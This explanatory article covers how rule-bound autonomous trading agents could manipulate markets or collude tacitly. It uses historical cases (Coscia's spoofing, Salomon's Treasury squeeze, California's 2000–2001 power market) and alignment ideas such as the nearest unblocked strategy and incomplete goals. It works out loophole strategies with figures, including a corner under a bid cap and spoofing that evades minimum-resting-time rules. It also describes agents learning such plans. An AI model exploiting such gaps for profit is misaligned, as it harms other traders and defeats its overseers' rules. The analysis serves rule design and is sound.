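# Market manipulation and tacit collusion by rule-bound autonomous trading agents

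## Trading agents, manipulation and collusion: the basics

Software places a large share of the orders on the world's financial and commodity markets. Much of it follows instructions that a programmer wrote in full. A rule-bound trading agent instead chooses its own orders to make a profit, within a written list of prohibitions and limits. The list might forbid it to trade under a false name or bid above a certain price.

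An agent can comply with every item on such a list and still do harm. It may gain control of so much of a commodity that other traders have to pay whatever it asks, which is a form of market manipulation. Or several agents may hold prices away from the competitive level without ever exchanging a message, which economists call tacit collusion. Human traders did both long before computers, but software that finds its own strategies can do either without anyone having planned it.

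### Order books, auctions and futures

An order book is an exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell one asset. Suppose the book for a share shows a bid to buy 100 shares at $9.99 and offers to sell 200 at $10.01 and 300 at $10.03. A trader who wants 300 shares at once buys the 200 at $10.01 and another 100 at $10.03. The cheapest remaining offer is now $10.03, so the purchase has raised the price.

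Orders also carry information. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a classic model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which a trader with private knowledge hides among others who trade for unrelated reasons. The dealer cannot tell whose orders are whose, so he sets the price from the total flow of orders. Anyone who can fake part of that flow can therefore mislead the dealer.

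In an auction, buyers submit bids before the price is set. Suppose a seller offers 100 tonnes of grain. Firm A bids for 60 tonnes at $210 a tonne, firm B for 50 at $205 and firm C for 40 at $200. The auctioneer fills the highest bid first, so A gets its 60 tonnes, B gets the remaining 40, and C gets nothing. If all winners pay the lowest winning bid, the price is $205 a tonne. In a double auction, sellers also submit offers, and the price is set where bids and offers cross. Some auctions have a bid cap, which limits either the price a bidder may offer or the share of the supply it may bid for. A quantity cap of 35 percent would limit firm A to 35 tonnes in this auction but would not limit what it buys elsewhere.

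A futures contract sets the price today for a sale on a later date. A miller might agree in March to buy 60 tonnes of grain in July at $200 a tonne. The seller need not own any grain in March, and most traders never handle the goods because they cancel their position with an opposite trade before July. But if the contract requires delivery, a seller who hasn't cancelled by the final date must deliver grain of the right grade to an approved warehouse. For a few days each season, sellers who still have a position but no grain to deliver must therefore buy at whatever price is available.

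### Corners, squeezes and spoofing

A corner is control of the available supply, and a squeeze uses that control to charge an inflated price to those who must buy. Suppose the approved warehouses hold 100 tonnes. A trader buys 80 of them at $200 a tonne and also buys July futures for 60 tonnes at the same price. The sellers of those futures owe 60 tonnes but can get only 20 from other owners. To settle the contracts for the remaining 40, the trader can demand $300 a tonne, which is $100 above the contract price and yields a gain of $4,000.

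The trader still has to sell 100 tonnes of grain, the original 80 and the 20 received by delivery. Selling it into a market that no longer needs it pushes the price down, and if the price falls to $160, the trader loses the whole gain. Anyone who attempts a corner is betting that they can sell the grain without such a loss. Corners are awkward for rule writers because each move looks ordinary. The trader bought grain, bought futures and declined to sell cheaply, without making a false statement or sending an order it did not mean to honour.

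Spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misread supply or demand, leaves a mark in the order book. *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016) reproduces a record from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of how the trader Michael Coscia did it by computer. Coscia placed an order to buy 17 lots at 115.86. Over the next quarter of a second, he added three much larger sell orders, totalling 261 lots, at slightly higher prices. This made it look as if a large seller had arrived. Other traders sold him the 17 lots at 115.86, and within about 30 milliseconds he had cancelled all three sell orders. He then did the reverse, placing buy orders for 309 lots and selling his 17 lots at 115.88. The whole cycle took 609 milliseconds and made a tiny profit, but a program can repeat it all day.

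American law defines these practices by their purpose. Wellman cites the definition used by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, which describes manipulation as intentional conduct designed to deceive investors by controlling or artificially affecting a market. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, describes spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". These definitions suit a case like Coscia's, where a person used a program to carry out a plan. It is much less clear how to apply them to software that began cancelling its orders because doing so was profitable.

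### Collusion and its two benchmarks

To tell whether traders are colluding, one needs to know what they would do if they were not. If two firms sell the same good, which costs them nothing to make, the price might be 12 minus the total quantity they sell. When each firm chooses its quantity to maximise its own profit, given what the other sells, each sells 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither firm can gain by changing its own quantity alone. The equilibrium of a single period of trading is the competitive benchmark.

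In the cartel benchmark, the firms instead maximise their joint profit. Each sells 3 at a price of 6 and earns 18. Analysts can place an observed profit on a scale from 0 at the competitive benchmark to 1 at the cartel benchmark, so a profit of 17 scores 0.5. With only two sellers, the firms earn a good deal even at the competitive benchmark, so profit alone is no sign of collusion.

The cartel outcome is fragile because each firm can gain by selling more. A firm whose rival sells 3 does best by selling 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and cuts the rival's profit to 13.5. In explicit collusion, firms hold back under an agreement reached in a meeting or by message, which competition law forbids. Tacit collusion involves no agreement, and each firm holds back because its rivals would punish a departure. If the rival would respond by going back to 4 for good, the firm that departs gains 2.25 once and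 loses 2 in every later period, so it will stay at 3 if it cares enough about those later periods.

That response by rivals enforces the high price, and without it a high price is not tacit collusion in this sense. Two badly trained agents might each sell 3 because neither ever learned that selling 4.5 would earn more. Customers pay the high price in either case, but the remedy may well differ.

### Three kinds of trading software

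A fixed algorithm does what its programmer specified and cannot discover a strategy that nobody put there. Anyone with access to the code can read its strategy. It can manipulate a market if someone writes it to, as Coscia's program shows, and it can also cause damage by mistake. *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) recounts the failure of the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, when a new system set off testing software instead of the live trading program. It sent out millions of bad orders, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

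Reinforcement learning makes such discoveries possible. An agent tries actions, usually in a simulated market, and comes to prefer those that earned more. The developer chooses the reward and the possible actions, and training produces the strategy, often as a large table or network of numbers that is hard to interpret. If the agent can place and cancel orders, and some pattern of cancellations raises profits, training will tend to reinforce that pattern even if the agent has no concept of deception.

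A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model instructed in ordinary language. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores what has happened, reasons about what to do, places an order and adjusts to the result. The agent can read news and company reports as well as prices. A developer can give it the same rule book as a human employee and read the reasons it writes for each trade. However, the paper cautions that making sure those reasons match what the agent actually does takes further design work.

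Research on such agents has grown quickly, but many tests do not fully reflect real trading conditions. Xia and colleagues gathered 185 studies up to September 2026, 80 of which tested a system in a historical or simulated market, on a benchmark or in live trading. Only 47 of the 80 explicitly accounted for trading costs. The three kinds of software also overlap in practice. A language-model agent can write and run a fixed algorithm, and developers use reinforcement learning to train language models too.

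### Wellman's four levels

Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, showed the Coscia record in a talk on 15 June 2016, at a colloquium in Berkeley on making AI robust and beneficial. He argued that trading algorithms differ from human traders in more than speed. They apply their models to circumstances that perhaps nobody anticipated, and their owners can copy them across securities and exchanges worldwide.

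He took as his model case an agent that looks for arbitrage, a profit from different prices for the same asset. In Kumar's example, a share trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another, and the agent buys in the cheaper market, sells in the dearer and keeps $2. Wellman set out four levels of behaviour for such an agent, from the mildest to the most aggressive:

1. It searches passively for price differences that already exist.
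2. It makes those differences larger by moving the market on purpose, for instance by spoofing.
3. It creates new differences, by introducing new financial instruments or by deliberately fragmenting the market.
4. It maliciously subverts markets. Kumar mentions breaking into accounts in order to report false events that move prices.

The goal is the same at all four levels. An instruction to profit from price differences covers both the honest $2 and the hacked account, and it doesn't specify where the agent should stop, so someone has to add a rule that does. A rule against spoofing can start from a legal definition. A rule about new financial instruments is harder to write, because introducing them is normal business for a bank and it is difficult to say in advance which ones an agent should not be allowed to invent. Wellman developed the argument with the finance scholar Uday Rajan in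 a paper for a July 2016 workshop on AI ethics, followed by a journal version in 2017. They expected more competent agents to take the initiative at more of these levels, and concluded that both the legal boundaries and the means of enforcing them needed work.

In 2016 this was mostly a forecast. Coscia had devised his scheme himself. Wellman's group had reproduced spoofing in simulated markets, where a spoofing agent could move the price by exploiting traders that learned from the order book. But Wellman still listed whether software could learn to manipulate without help as an open question, and he told Kumar that outsiders did not know how far trading firms had automated manipulation. The levels also leave out collusion, which takes at least two agents, because they describe a single agent facing a market.

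### How far agents are in use

According to Kumar, algorithms of some kind handled more than half of the trading volume in US shares in 2016. It is unclear how much of that trading involved agents that choose their own strategies, because trading firms keep their methods secret. Language-model agents are easier to track because brokers have begun to offer them to the public.

In May 2026 the American retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can trade without the customer approving each order, but only with money the customer has put into that account. The Information reported in July that customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts, about one for every 400 customers, and that they were mostly experimenting. Some set different agents against each other to see which did better. By late October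 the agent accounts held more than $250 million, out of nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to the earnings call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). By then Robinhood had also built agents into its own app. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com, eToro and Coinbase among the firms with related services, and notes that older brokers such as Schwab have held back.

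The average Robinhood agent account probably holds less than $4,000, which is too little to corner a market. If these accounts pose a risk, it is more likely to come from thousands of them running on the same few models and reacting alike.

It is less clear how far banks and fund managers have adopted trading agents. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported in July that major US banks were giving agents real jobs, some of them in trading and treasury. But in November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) found that professional traders expected the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, though they have an obvious interest in thinking so. The two reports may also be about different things, since "agent" has no settled meaning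 in the industry. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to be skeptical of banks' claims of adoption for this reason. An agent that works out how best to carry out a purchase, for example, has a smaller role than one that decides what to buy. The deputy investment chief of the fund manager Acadian told Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, that the firm combines AI-driven execution with human oversight. Some banks are also tightening controls to keep their own agents from going rogue, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026).

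### Who can see and change what

Four parties share the work of keeping a trading agent within bounds, and each has only part of the evidence.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent's code or instructions, its training and its behaviour in tests | The reward, the actions open to the agent, the written rules |
| Trading firm | Its own orders, holdings and profits in every market where it trades | Limits on size, human approval of orders, the off switch |
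| Exchange | Every order and cancellation on its own venue, and who sent it | The design of the market, position limits, access |
| Regulator | Records from firms and exchanges, mostly after the event | Binding rules for all of them, and penalties |

A developer does not know which other agents its agent will encounter. A trading firm cannot see its rivals' holdings, so it may not realise how much of a scarce supply it controls. An exchange can compare two agents' orders, which neither owner can do, but it cannot see the agents' instructions or what they do on other venues. A regulator can in principle combine all of this information, but Wellman thought in 2016 that agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission were "really outgunned" in technology and expertise.

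Exchanges may have more power here than the table suggests. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment in which simulated traders bid at random, barred only from trading at a loss. The market was still nearly as efficient as it is with human traders, which suggests that a market's rules can produce much of its efficiency, whoever trades in it. Exchanges do change their rules deliberately. The US exchange IEX, for example, delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of the fastest firms.

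Private investors who use their own agents don't fit this division of labour well. Robinhood's terms state that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that customers connect, and that customers must make sure their agent is operating as intended. If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood's support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. Otherwise the customer takes on the trading firm's role. The customer has a live activity feed and a button to disconnect the agent, but no compliance department.

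## Writing the rules and finding what they leave open

A trading firm with a compliance department and a private customer with an off switch both start by writing down what the agent may not do. An agent can obey these rules and still do harm, so the rule writer should look for harmful actions the rules allow before the agent finds them. In simple cases, this can be done on paper.

### A procedure for finding gaps

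1. Name the harm. Write down who loses and why, without mentioning any technique. "People who have to buy the good pay far more than it is worth, because one trader controls the supply" describes a harm, whereas "the agent bids too high" describes one way of causing it.
2. Write the rule in terms that someone can check against the agent's orders.
3. Note which variable the rule limits. It may be the price bid, the quantity, the trader's identity or the type of order. Note also which market the rule covers.
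4. List the variables left free. These usually include the price at which the agent sells, what it does in other markets, when it trades and whether it sells at all.
5. Look for a profitable plan that uses only the free variables and ends in the harm from step 1.

Such a plan is a loophole strategy because it breaks no written rule yet causes the harm the rules exist to prevent. A new rule against it will limit one more variable and leave others free, so the rule writer has to go back to step 3.

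For step 5, it helps to ask who would have to pay the agent more than the good is worth, and why they couldn't refuse. In a squeeze, the victims can't refuse because they have promised to deliver something the agent owns. In an emergency, a buyer may have no time to look elsewhere. If everyone on the other side can walk away, the plan will probably fail.

### A corner under a bid cap

Suppose a trading agent may not bid above 105 or use another trader's name. The market has 100 units of a good whose fair value is 100 each. These two rules leave the agent free to choose how much it buys, what it does in futures and what price it asks when it sells.

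The agent buys 80 units at an average of 102, never bidding above 105. It also holds futures for 60 units, bought at 100. As in the grain corner described earlier, the futures sellers can find only 20 units elsewhere and must buy the other 40 from the agent, which asks 150.

| Step | Units the agent holds | Its cash so far |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 80 units at an average of 102 | 80 | −8,160 |
| Sells 40 units at 150 | 40 | −2,160 |
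| Takes delivery of 60 units at 100 | 100 | −8,160 |
| Sells all 100 units at 100 | 0 | +1,840 |

The agent immediately buys back, at 100, the 40 units it sold at 150. It ends with the entire supply and gains 1,840 if the units then sell at 100, or 1,340 if they sell at 95. It loses money only if the price falls below 81.60. It trades under its own name throughout, and the cap never restricts its selling price.

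Changing one variable at a time shows where the profit comes from. Without the futures, nobody has to buy from the agent, and it loses 160 by buying 80 units at 102 and selling them at 100. If it holds 40 units instead of 80, the sellers can find all 60 elsewhere and there is no squeeze. If it asks 105 instead of 150, it gains 40 when the units later sell at 100 and loses 460 when they sell at 95.

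The number of units the sellers must buy from the agent equals its holding plus its futures minus the total supply, here 80 + 60 − 100 = 40. A limit on holdings alone or futures alone can therefore fail to prevent this. A combined limit of 100 units would stop this agent, but two agents could still split the position between them.

The example also assumes the sellers will pay 150 rather than break their contracts. If the penalty for failing to deliver were 20 a unit, no seller would pay more than 120, and the agent's gain would fall to 640. So the contract's terms can limit a squeeze even when the agent's rules do not.

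### What common rules stop and miss

The same exercise works for other rules, and official investigations have already found some of the gaps. The *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992), by the US Treasury, Securities and Exchange Commission and Federal Reserve, describes how securities dealers got round a size limit on bids meant for small investors, who could buy at the average auction price without naming a price. The dealers had a list of people, often their own employees, each bid the maximum and sell to the firm soon afterwards. Other examples appear in *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), a study of California's power crisis by the staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

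| Rule | Variable it limits | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the price bid | Price when buying | Driving a price up by overbidding | High asking prices after a corner |
| Cap on the price asked in one market | Price when selling there | Inflated prices in that market | Sales elsewhere, refusal to sell, and sellers who all settle on the cap |
| Cap on one bidder's share of an auction | Quantity bid for | One bidder openly taking most of the supply | Purchases after the auction, and several bidders whose holdings add up |
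| Limit on holdings of a good | Quantity owned | One account holding most of the supply | Futures, and stock that others hold on the agent's behalf |
| Size limit on bids at the average price | Quantity per person | Large firms using terms meant for small investors | Employees who bid and then sell to the firm |
| Ban on impersonation | Identity | Bids in a customer's name without permission | Real customers who bid alongside the firm |
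| Ban on orders the agent intends to cancel | Order type | Spoofing | Real purchases that push the price up |
| Ban on false information | Statements to the market operator | Invented demand or deliveries | Plans that need no false statement |

### Salomon Brothers and the 35 percent limit

The US Treasury borrows by auctioning notes and bonds. In the early 1990s, dealers submitted sealed bids, each naming a quantity and the yield, or return, the dealer would accept. The Treasury filled the bids with the lowest yields first. If the bids at the highest accepted yield exceeded the amount left, each received the same fraction of the quantity it had requested. No bidder could win more than 35 percent of an issue.

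By 1991, the Treasury had already closed one loophole in this rule. At first the rule limited only what a bidder could win, so a dealer could get a larger share by bidding for far more than 35 percent and having the Treasury scale the bids down. In July 1990 Salomon Brothers, a large Wall Street dealer, bid for more than 100 percent of an issue of government-backed bonds. The Treasury then limited bids at any single yield to 35 percent too, but the rule still depended on bidders identifying themselves truthfully.

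Salomon got round the 35 percent bidding limit by submitting false customer bids. On 27 December 1990, when the Treasury sold $8.5 billion of four-year notes, Salomon bid for the full 35 percent itself and entered another $1 billion bid in the name of a customer who had not authorised it. The Treasury filled 51 percent of each bid. Salomon received 24 percent of the issue, within the limit on awards but well above the 18 percent it got from its own bid.

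On 21 February 1991, the Treasury auctioned $9 billion of five-year notes, and Salomon bid for $3.15 billion, again the full 35 percent. It also entered two false bids of the same size, in the names of the Quantum Fund and Mercury Asset Management, according to the regulator's order as reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare. The three bids totaled 105 percent of the issue and won about 57 percent of it.

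Officials found one of these bids by accident. Salomon had given the customer's name as Warburg Asset Management, and S.G. Warburg, a dealer in the same corporate group, had bid in the same auction. Officials wanted to know only whether the two should count as one bidder. After researching the question, the Treasury wrote to Mercury in April and sent a copy to Paul Mozer, who ran Salomon's government bond trading. Salomon's top executives learned that month that the bid was false, but the firm did not disclose its irregularities to the government until August.

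By then there had been a squeeze in the two-year notes auctioned on 22 May. Salomon bid $4.2 billion for itself, just below the limit of $4.287 billion. It also bid $4.287 billion for one customer, $2 billion for another and $130 million for several more. The Los Angeles Times (1991), citing Salomon's report to Congress, identified the two large customers as the Quantum Fund and Tiger Investments. Salomon bid at a yield of 6.81 percent, slightly more aggressive than the 6.83 percent at which the notes had been trading just before the auction, and the Treasury filled these bids in full.

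Salomon broke the rules in two ways. Its customer said it had authorised only $1.5 billion of the $2 billion bid, and Salomon took the other $500 million. The firm also failed to report the $590 million of notes it had already bought in advance trading, which counted towards its limit.

These breaches explain only a small part of the corner, so even a perfectly enforced ban on impersonation would have left most of the position in place. After further purchases, Salomon and its customers held about 94 percent of the issue. Without the disputed $500 million and the unreported $590 million, the auction bids would still have come to about $10.1 billion, or 83 percent of the issue. The Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve acknowledged that most of the 94 percent came from customer-authorised bids within the 35 percent limit. Salomon had financed the two funds' purchases.

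The victims were dealers who had sold the notes before the auction, expecting to buy them more cheaply later. According to the Justice Department, they had to deliver that exact issue. A dealer who couldn't buy the notes could borrow them, in effect by lending money to their owner at a low interest rate. Salomon could borrow against its notes at rates generally one to two percentage points below normal. Part of Salomon's benefit therefore came through the lending market, which the auction limit did not cover.

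The two-year notes auctioned a month earlier, on 24 April, come closer to a case in which every bidder obeyed the auction rule. The awards were not particularly concentrated, but a shortage appeared almost four weeks later, apparently because holders did not make the notes available to borrowers. The joint report did not conclude whether anyone had manipulated that market. Either way, a limit on auction bids could hardly have prevented a shortage that arose from what holders did weeks later.

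Salomon agreed in 1992 to pay $290 million to settle Justice Department and SEC charges that it was involved in ten false bids totalling $15.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Salomon Bros. Fined $27.8 Million* (1992).

Several of the new auction rules dealt with bidders' identities. A customer who won more than $500 million had to confirm the bid in writing by 10 a.m. on the next business day. If the customer's dealer had also won more than 25 percent of the issue, officials would telephone the customer as well, without revealing the size of the dealer's award. They spot-checked other large bids in the same way. The Treasury also let all registered government securities dealers bid for customers, which only banks and the largest dealers could do before.

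Under its new policy on shortages, the Treasury promised to sell more of any security in acute and lasting shortage, without requiring evidence of manipulation. This deals with the harm directly, whichever variable a trader used to cause it. The Treasury had been reluctant because buyers might demand a higher yield if the supply could grow later, and because traders would accuse it of favouring one side. But it decided that the damage from long squeezes could be worse. Few other rule writers have this option, because most cannot increase the supply of what is traded, such as grain.

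### California's power market in 2000 and 2001

Unlike Salomon, which needed false names for part of its plan, some of the traders who worked around California's price caps could do so without making any false statements.

California opened a competitive wholesale electricity market in 1998. The three large utilities had to buy their power through an exchange, mostly a day ahead. The grid operator then ran a real-time market to cover the small differences between planned and actual demand. It capped prices in this market at $750 per megawatt-hour in May 2000 and $250 by December. When the market did not supply enough power, the operator bought more separately at the last minute, with no cap, because it would pay almost any price to avoid a blackout.

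The cap limited the price in one market. It left sellers free to choose where and when they sold.

The simplest plan was to buy power in California, where prices were capped, and sell it in a neighbouring state that had no cap. According to an internal memo from the energy company Enron, quoted by Rampton, traders could buy at $250 and sell at $1,200, with no problem except a "public relations risk". FERC's staff cited government figures showing that monthly exports from May to October 2000 were 40 to 230 percent higher than in the same months of the previous two years. No market rule prohibited exports. The staff considered each sale rational for the company that made it, but concluded that the sales together had added to the scarcity in California.

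Another strategy, known as ricochet, also used the gap between day-ahead and real-time trading. A company bought power in California a day ahead, sent it to a partner outside the state for a fee and sold it back to the grid operator in real time. If the operator was short, the price could be well above the cap. Data from the first week of December 2000 suggested that ten companies and public bodies might have made close to $10 million this way. The staff considered this an exercise of market power rather than ordinary arbitrage, because the seller raised the price at the last minute, when the buyer could not refuse.

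Buyers also worked around the cap. It was meant to protect them, but it applied only in the real-time market, which gave them a reason to delay purchases. Pacific Gas and Electric, the largest buyer, expected its customers to need 9,060 megawatts between noon and 1 p.m. on 26 August 2000. It offered to buy all of that a day ahead only if the price was $75 or less, and half of it if the price was $200. The price was $249.39, so the utility bought 3,813 megawatts and left more than 5,200 to the real-time market. This lowered its costs in the day-ahead market, but it meant relying on the least secure source of supply. The real-time market was designed for less than 5 percent of the state's energy, and the extra demand pushed the grid operator into uncapped emergency purchases.

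Some of Enron's other schemes depended on false information. In one, Enron overstated its demand so that it could deliver surplus power and collect the real-time price. In another, it scheduled power in a circle, against the direction in which a transmission line was overloaded, and was paid for relieving the overload although no power flowed.

Enron also filed false schedules to make a line between northern and southern California look overloaded. It had paid $3.6 million for most of the transmission rights on that line and collected about $33 million from them in July and August 2000. The staff found that Enron had generally failed to move the price. Most of the income arose because the utilities were understating their own demand.

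The market's rules contained a broad clause against gaming, defined as "taking unfair advantage of the rules and procedures" in ways that harm efficiency and consumers. The staff conceded that the clause did not expressly forbid any specific practice, but argued that it had put companies on notice. They concluded that ricochet trades, false schedules and the utilities' understated demand all broke the market rules, and attributed the exports mainly to the difference in rules between states. In June 2003 the commission itself described the practices that had violated the rules as "rooted in deception or misrepresentation" (FERC, 2003), a description that does not fit an openly reported export.

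The clearest loophole strategy in the investigation was in the market for natural gas, which fuelled many of the power stations. The energy company Reliant bought its gas at Topock, a trading point on the California border, where it often bought and sold many times what it needed in quick bursts. Its buying pushed the price up, and it sold the surplus near the top, which reduced the overall cost of the gas it kept. From December 2000 to February 2001, Reliant was a party to nearly half of the spot trades at Topock on Enron's trading platform. FERC's staff estimated that its trading added about $8.54 per million British thermal units to the gas price in December 2000, and about $1.69 on average over nine months. They nevertheless concluded that Reliant had not violated its authorisation to sell gas, because the regulation contained no explicit prohibition, and they recommended adding one.

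The staff rejected others' accusation that the energy company Williams had cornered the gas market in southern California in January 2001. They found that Williams had bought roughly what it needed and accounted for only a small share of demand. Comparing purchases with needs is also a useful check on a trading agent, at least when its owner uses the goods.

None of this shows that loophole strategies caused the crisis. The staff blamed a supply shortage and poor market design, and FERC's summary of their findings states that attempted manipulation would not have succeeded without those conditions. The grid operator also concluded that Enron's schemes had not caused the blackouts.

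FERC's *Addressing the 2000–2001 Western Energy Crisis* (2005) describes how the commission repeatedly changed the rules during the crisis. In November 2000 it ordered that bids above $150 could no longer set the price for the whole market. In December it made buyers who had understated their demand pay for the emergency purchases, and it ended the requirement that utilities trade through the exchange. In June 2001 it capped prices again but also required generators to run, so that sellers could no longer respond to the cap by holding back supply. The commission reported that these orders calmed the market and that prices never reached the new limits.

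In November 2003 the commission adopted general rules against manipulation. Its staff had also recommended a ban on false information as a condition of every licence to sell power at market prices. Such a ban would cover the invented demand and the circular deliveries, but not openly reported exports to a state without a price cap, or purchases like Reliant's, which were real trades at real prices.

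## Why adding rules does not close every gap

The Treasury and FERC both wrote new rules after traders found gaps in the old ones. One quick argument that repeating this would never close every gap is that an agent has infinitely many strategies and a rule book has finitely many rules, so some harmful strategy must always escape.

That argument fails because a single rule can forbid infinitely many strategies. A ban on bids above 105, for example, forbids every strategy that includes a bid at any higher price. A ban on all trading would prevent every harmful trade, but it would also make the agent useless.

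A well-chosen rule can provably close a gap, as the combined limit on holdings and futures does in the corner described earlier, provided the other owners are willing to sell. But this proof covers only one agent, one market and two ways to build a position. Real trading involves more of each, so gaps are likely in practice.

### The next-best plan

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital encyclopedia entry by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how an agent whose harmful plan is penalised by its programmers turns to the best plan that avoids the penalty. The new plan is often a close variant of the old one, because similar plans are attractive for the same reasons. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with the goal of human happiness plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on their list, and later to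 paying humans to administer the heroin.

The same thing can happen with spoofing. Suppose an agent posts a large order that it does not want anyone to accept. Other traders take 0.2 seconds to react, and misleading them earns the agent $20. For every tenth of a second that the order stands, somebody has a 1 percent chance of accepting it, which would cost the agent $200. If the agent placed the order further from the market price, it would earn only $8, but the risk would be one-fifth as high.

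| Minimum time an order must stand | The agent's best plan | Gain | Expected cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Order near the market price, cancelled after 0.2 seconds | $20 | $4 | $16 |
| 0.5 seconds | Order near the market price, cancelled after 0.5 seconds | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 second | Order further away, cancelled after 1 second | $8 | $4 | $4 |

Each rule makes spoofing less profitable, but neither ends it. Each time, the agent would learn the new plan through reinforcement learning, because that plan earned more than the alternatives.

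Yudkowsky expects this problem only when the agent chooses its actions by their consequences, or conducts some similar search. A fixed algorithm does no such search, so a new rule will not lead it to a new strategy unless a programmer rewrites it. The setting must also be too complicated for anyone to list all the relevant alternatives close to a forbidden plan. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who bars an agent from the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent. Nobody can do that for a market with many prices, several linked contracts and other traders who adapt.

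The last condition is that the designers cannot state exactly what they want. Chess programmers can define checkmate precisely, so they do not have to keep patching their programs. A trading firm can define profit precisely, but it cannot do the same for profit made without harming the market.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that he agreed with the basic view but drew a different lesson. He thought that a system built to maximise something while avoiding a few listed bad solutions "looks totally doomed", and that sensible developers would mostly not build one. This reply is less reassuring in trading, where agents are usually designed to pursue profit within a list of prohibitions.

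### Contracts with missing terms

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts between people. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably do not intend this seemingly complete agreement to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

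Some terms are missing from a contract because nobody thought of the situation, and others because writing them down would have cost too much. A term may also depend on something a court could not verify. For example, a rule that a trading agent may buy only the grain its owner needs has this weakness if nobody outside the firm can check how much the owner needs. People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide.

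Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts, and that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also draw on a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may therefore be better, even though the scores are easy to measure. A trading firm can measure profit precisely but can hardly measure its agent's effect on the market, so it might do better to reward the agent less strongly for profit.

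They also suggest rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. A trading agent's reward could then reflect fines and lost customers as well as trading profit. That would align the agent more closely with its owner's interests, but the reward would still leave out the losses of strangers who pay an inflated price in a squeeze.

People manage with incomplete contracts because they do not rely on the written terms alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker who both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward does not depend on the vase. The worker's contract does not mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

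The paper concludes that AI systems will need some way to consult such outside norms. A reinforcement-learning trader that receives only prices and quantities cannot do this. A language-model agent has probably been trained on a good deal of text about market manipulation and may recognise a squeeze that no rule mentions, but it may still carry out the squeeze for profit.

### Goals that leave something out

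*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically when an incomplete goal does harm. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the machine's goal includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so at some point the machine can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's goal. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being at 7 each, and none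 can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the machine's goal | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the total value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. Someone who stopped watching midway would conclude that the system worked well.

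The paper's first theorem explains the last row. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. If one were higher, the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise its score, so the state would not be final.

Reaching the minimum can be disastrous, and the second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. First, roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each further increase in an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any fixed incomplete goal then eventually reduces the person's welfare below any given level. In the example, the floor at zero prevents this unlimited loss.

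In this model, a prohibition raises the minimum value of an omitted attribute. A rule that keeps diversity at 4 or above raises the final total from 14.1 to 17.0, which is higher than the starting total. A second rule that keeps well-being at 4 or above brings it to 19.7, close to the maximum of 20. Adding rules can therefore help, but the theorem shows how much can still depend on the attributes that no rule protects.

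The theorem applies to trading only where an agent can profit at the expense of something else people value. A squeeze is such a case, but much ordinary trading isn't. For example, an agent that always stands ready to buy and sell earns money while making it easier for others to trade. The danger comes when the agent has used up such opportunities and can raise its profit further only by harmful means. An agent with very little money may never reach that point.

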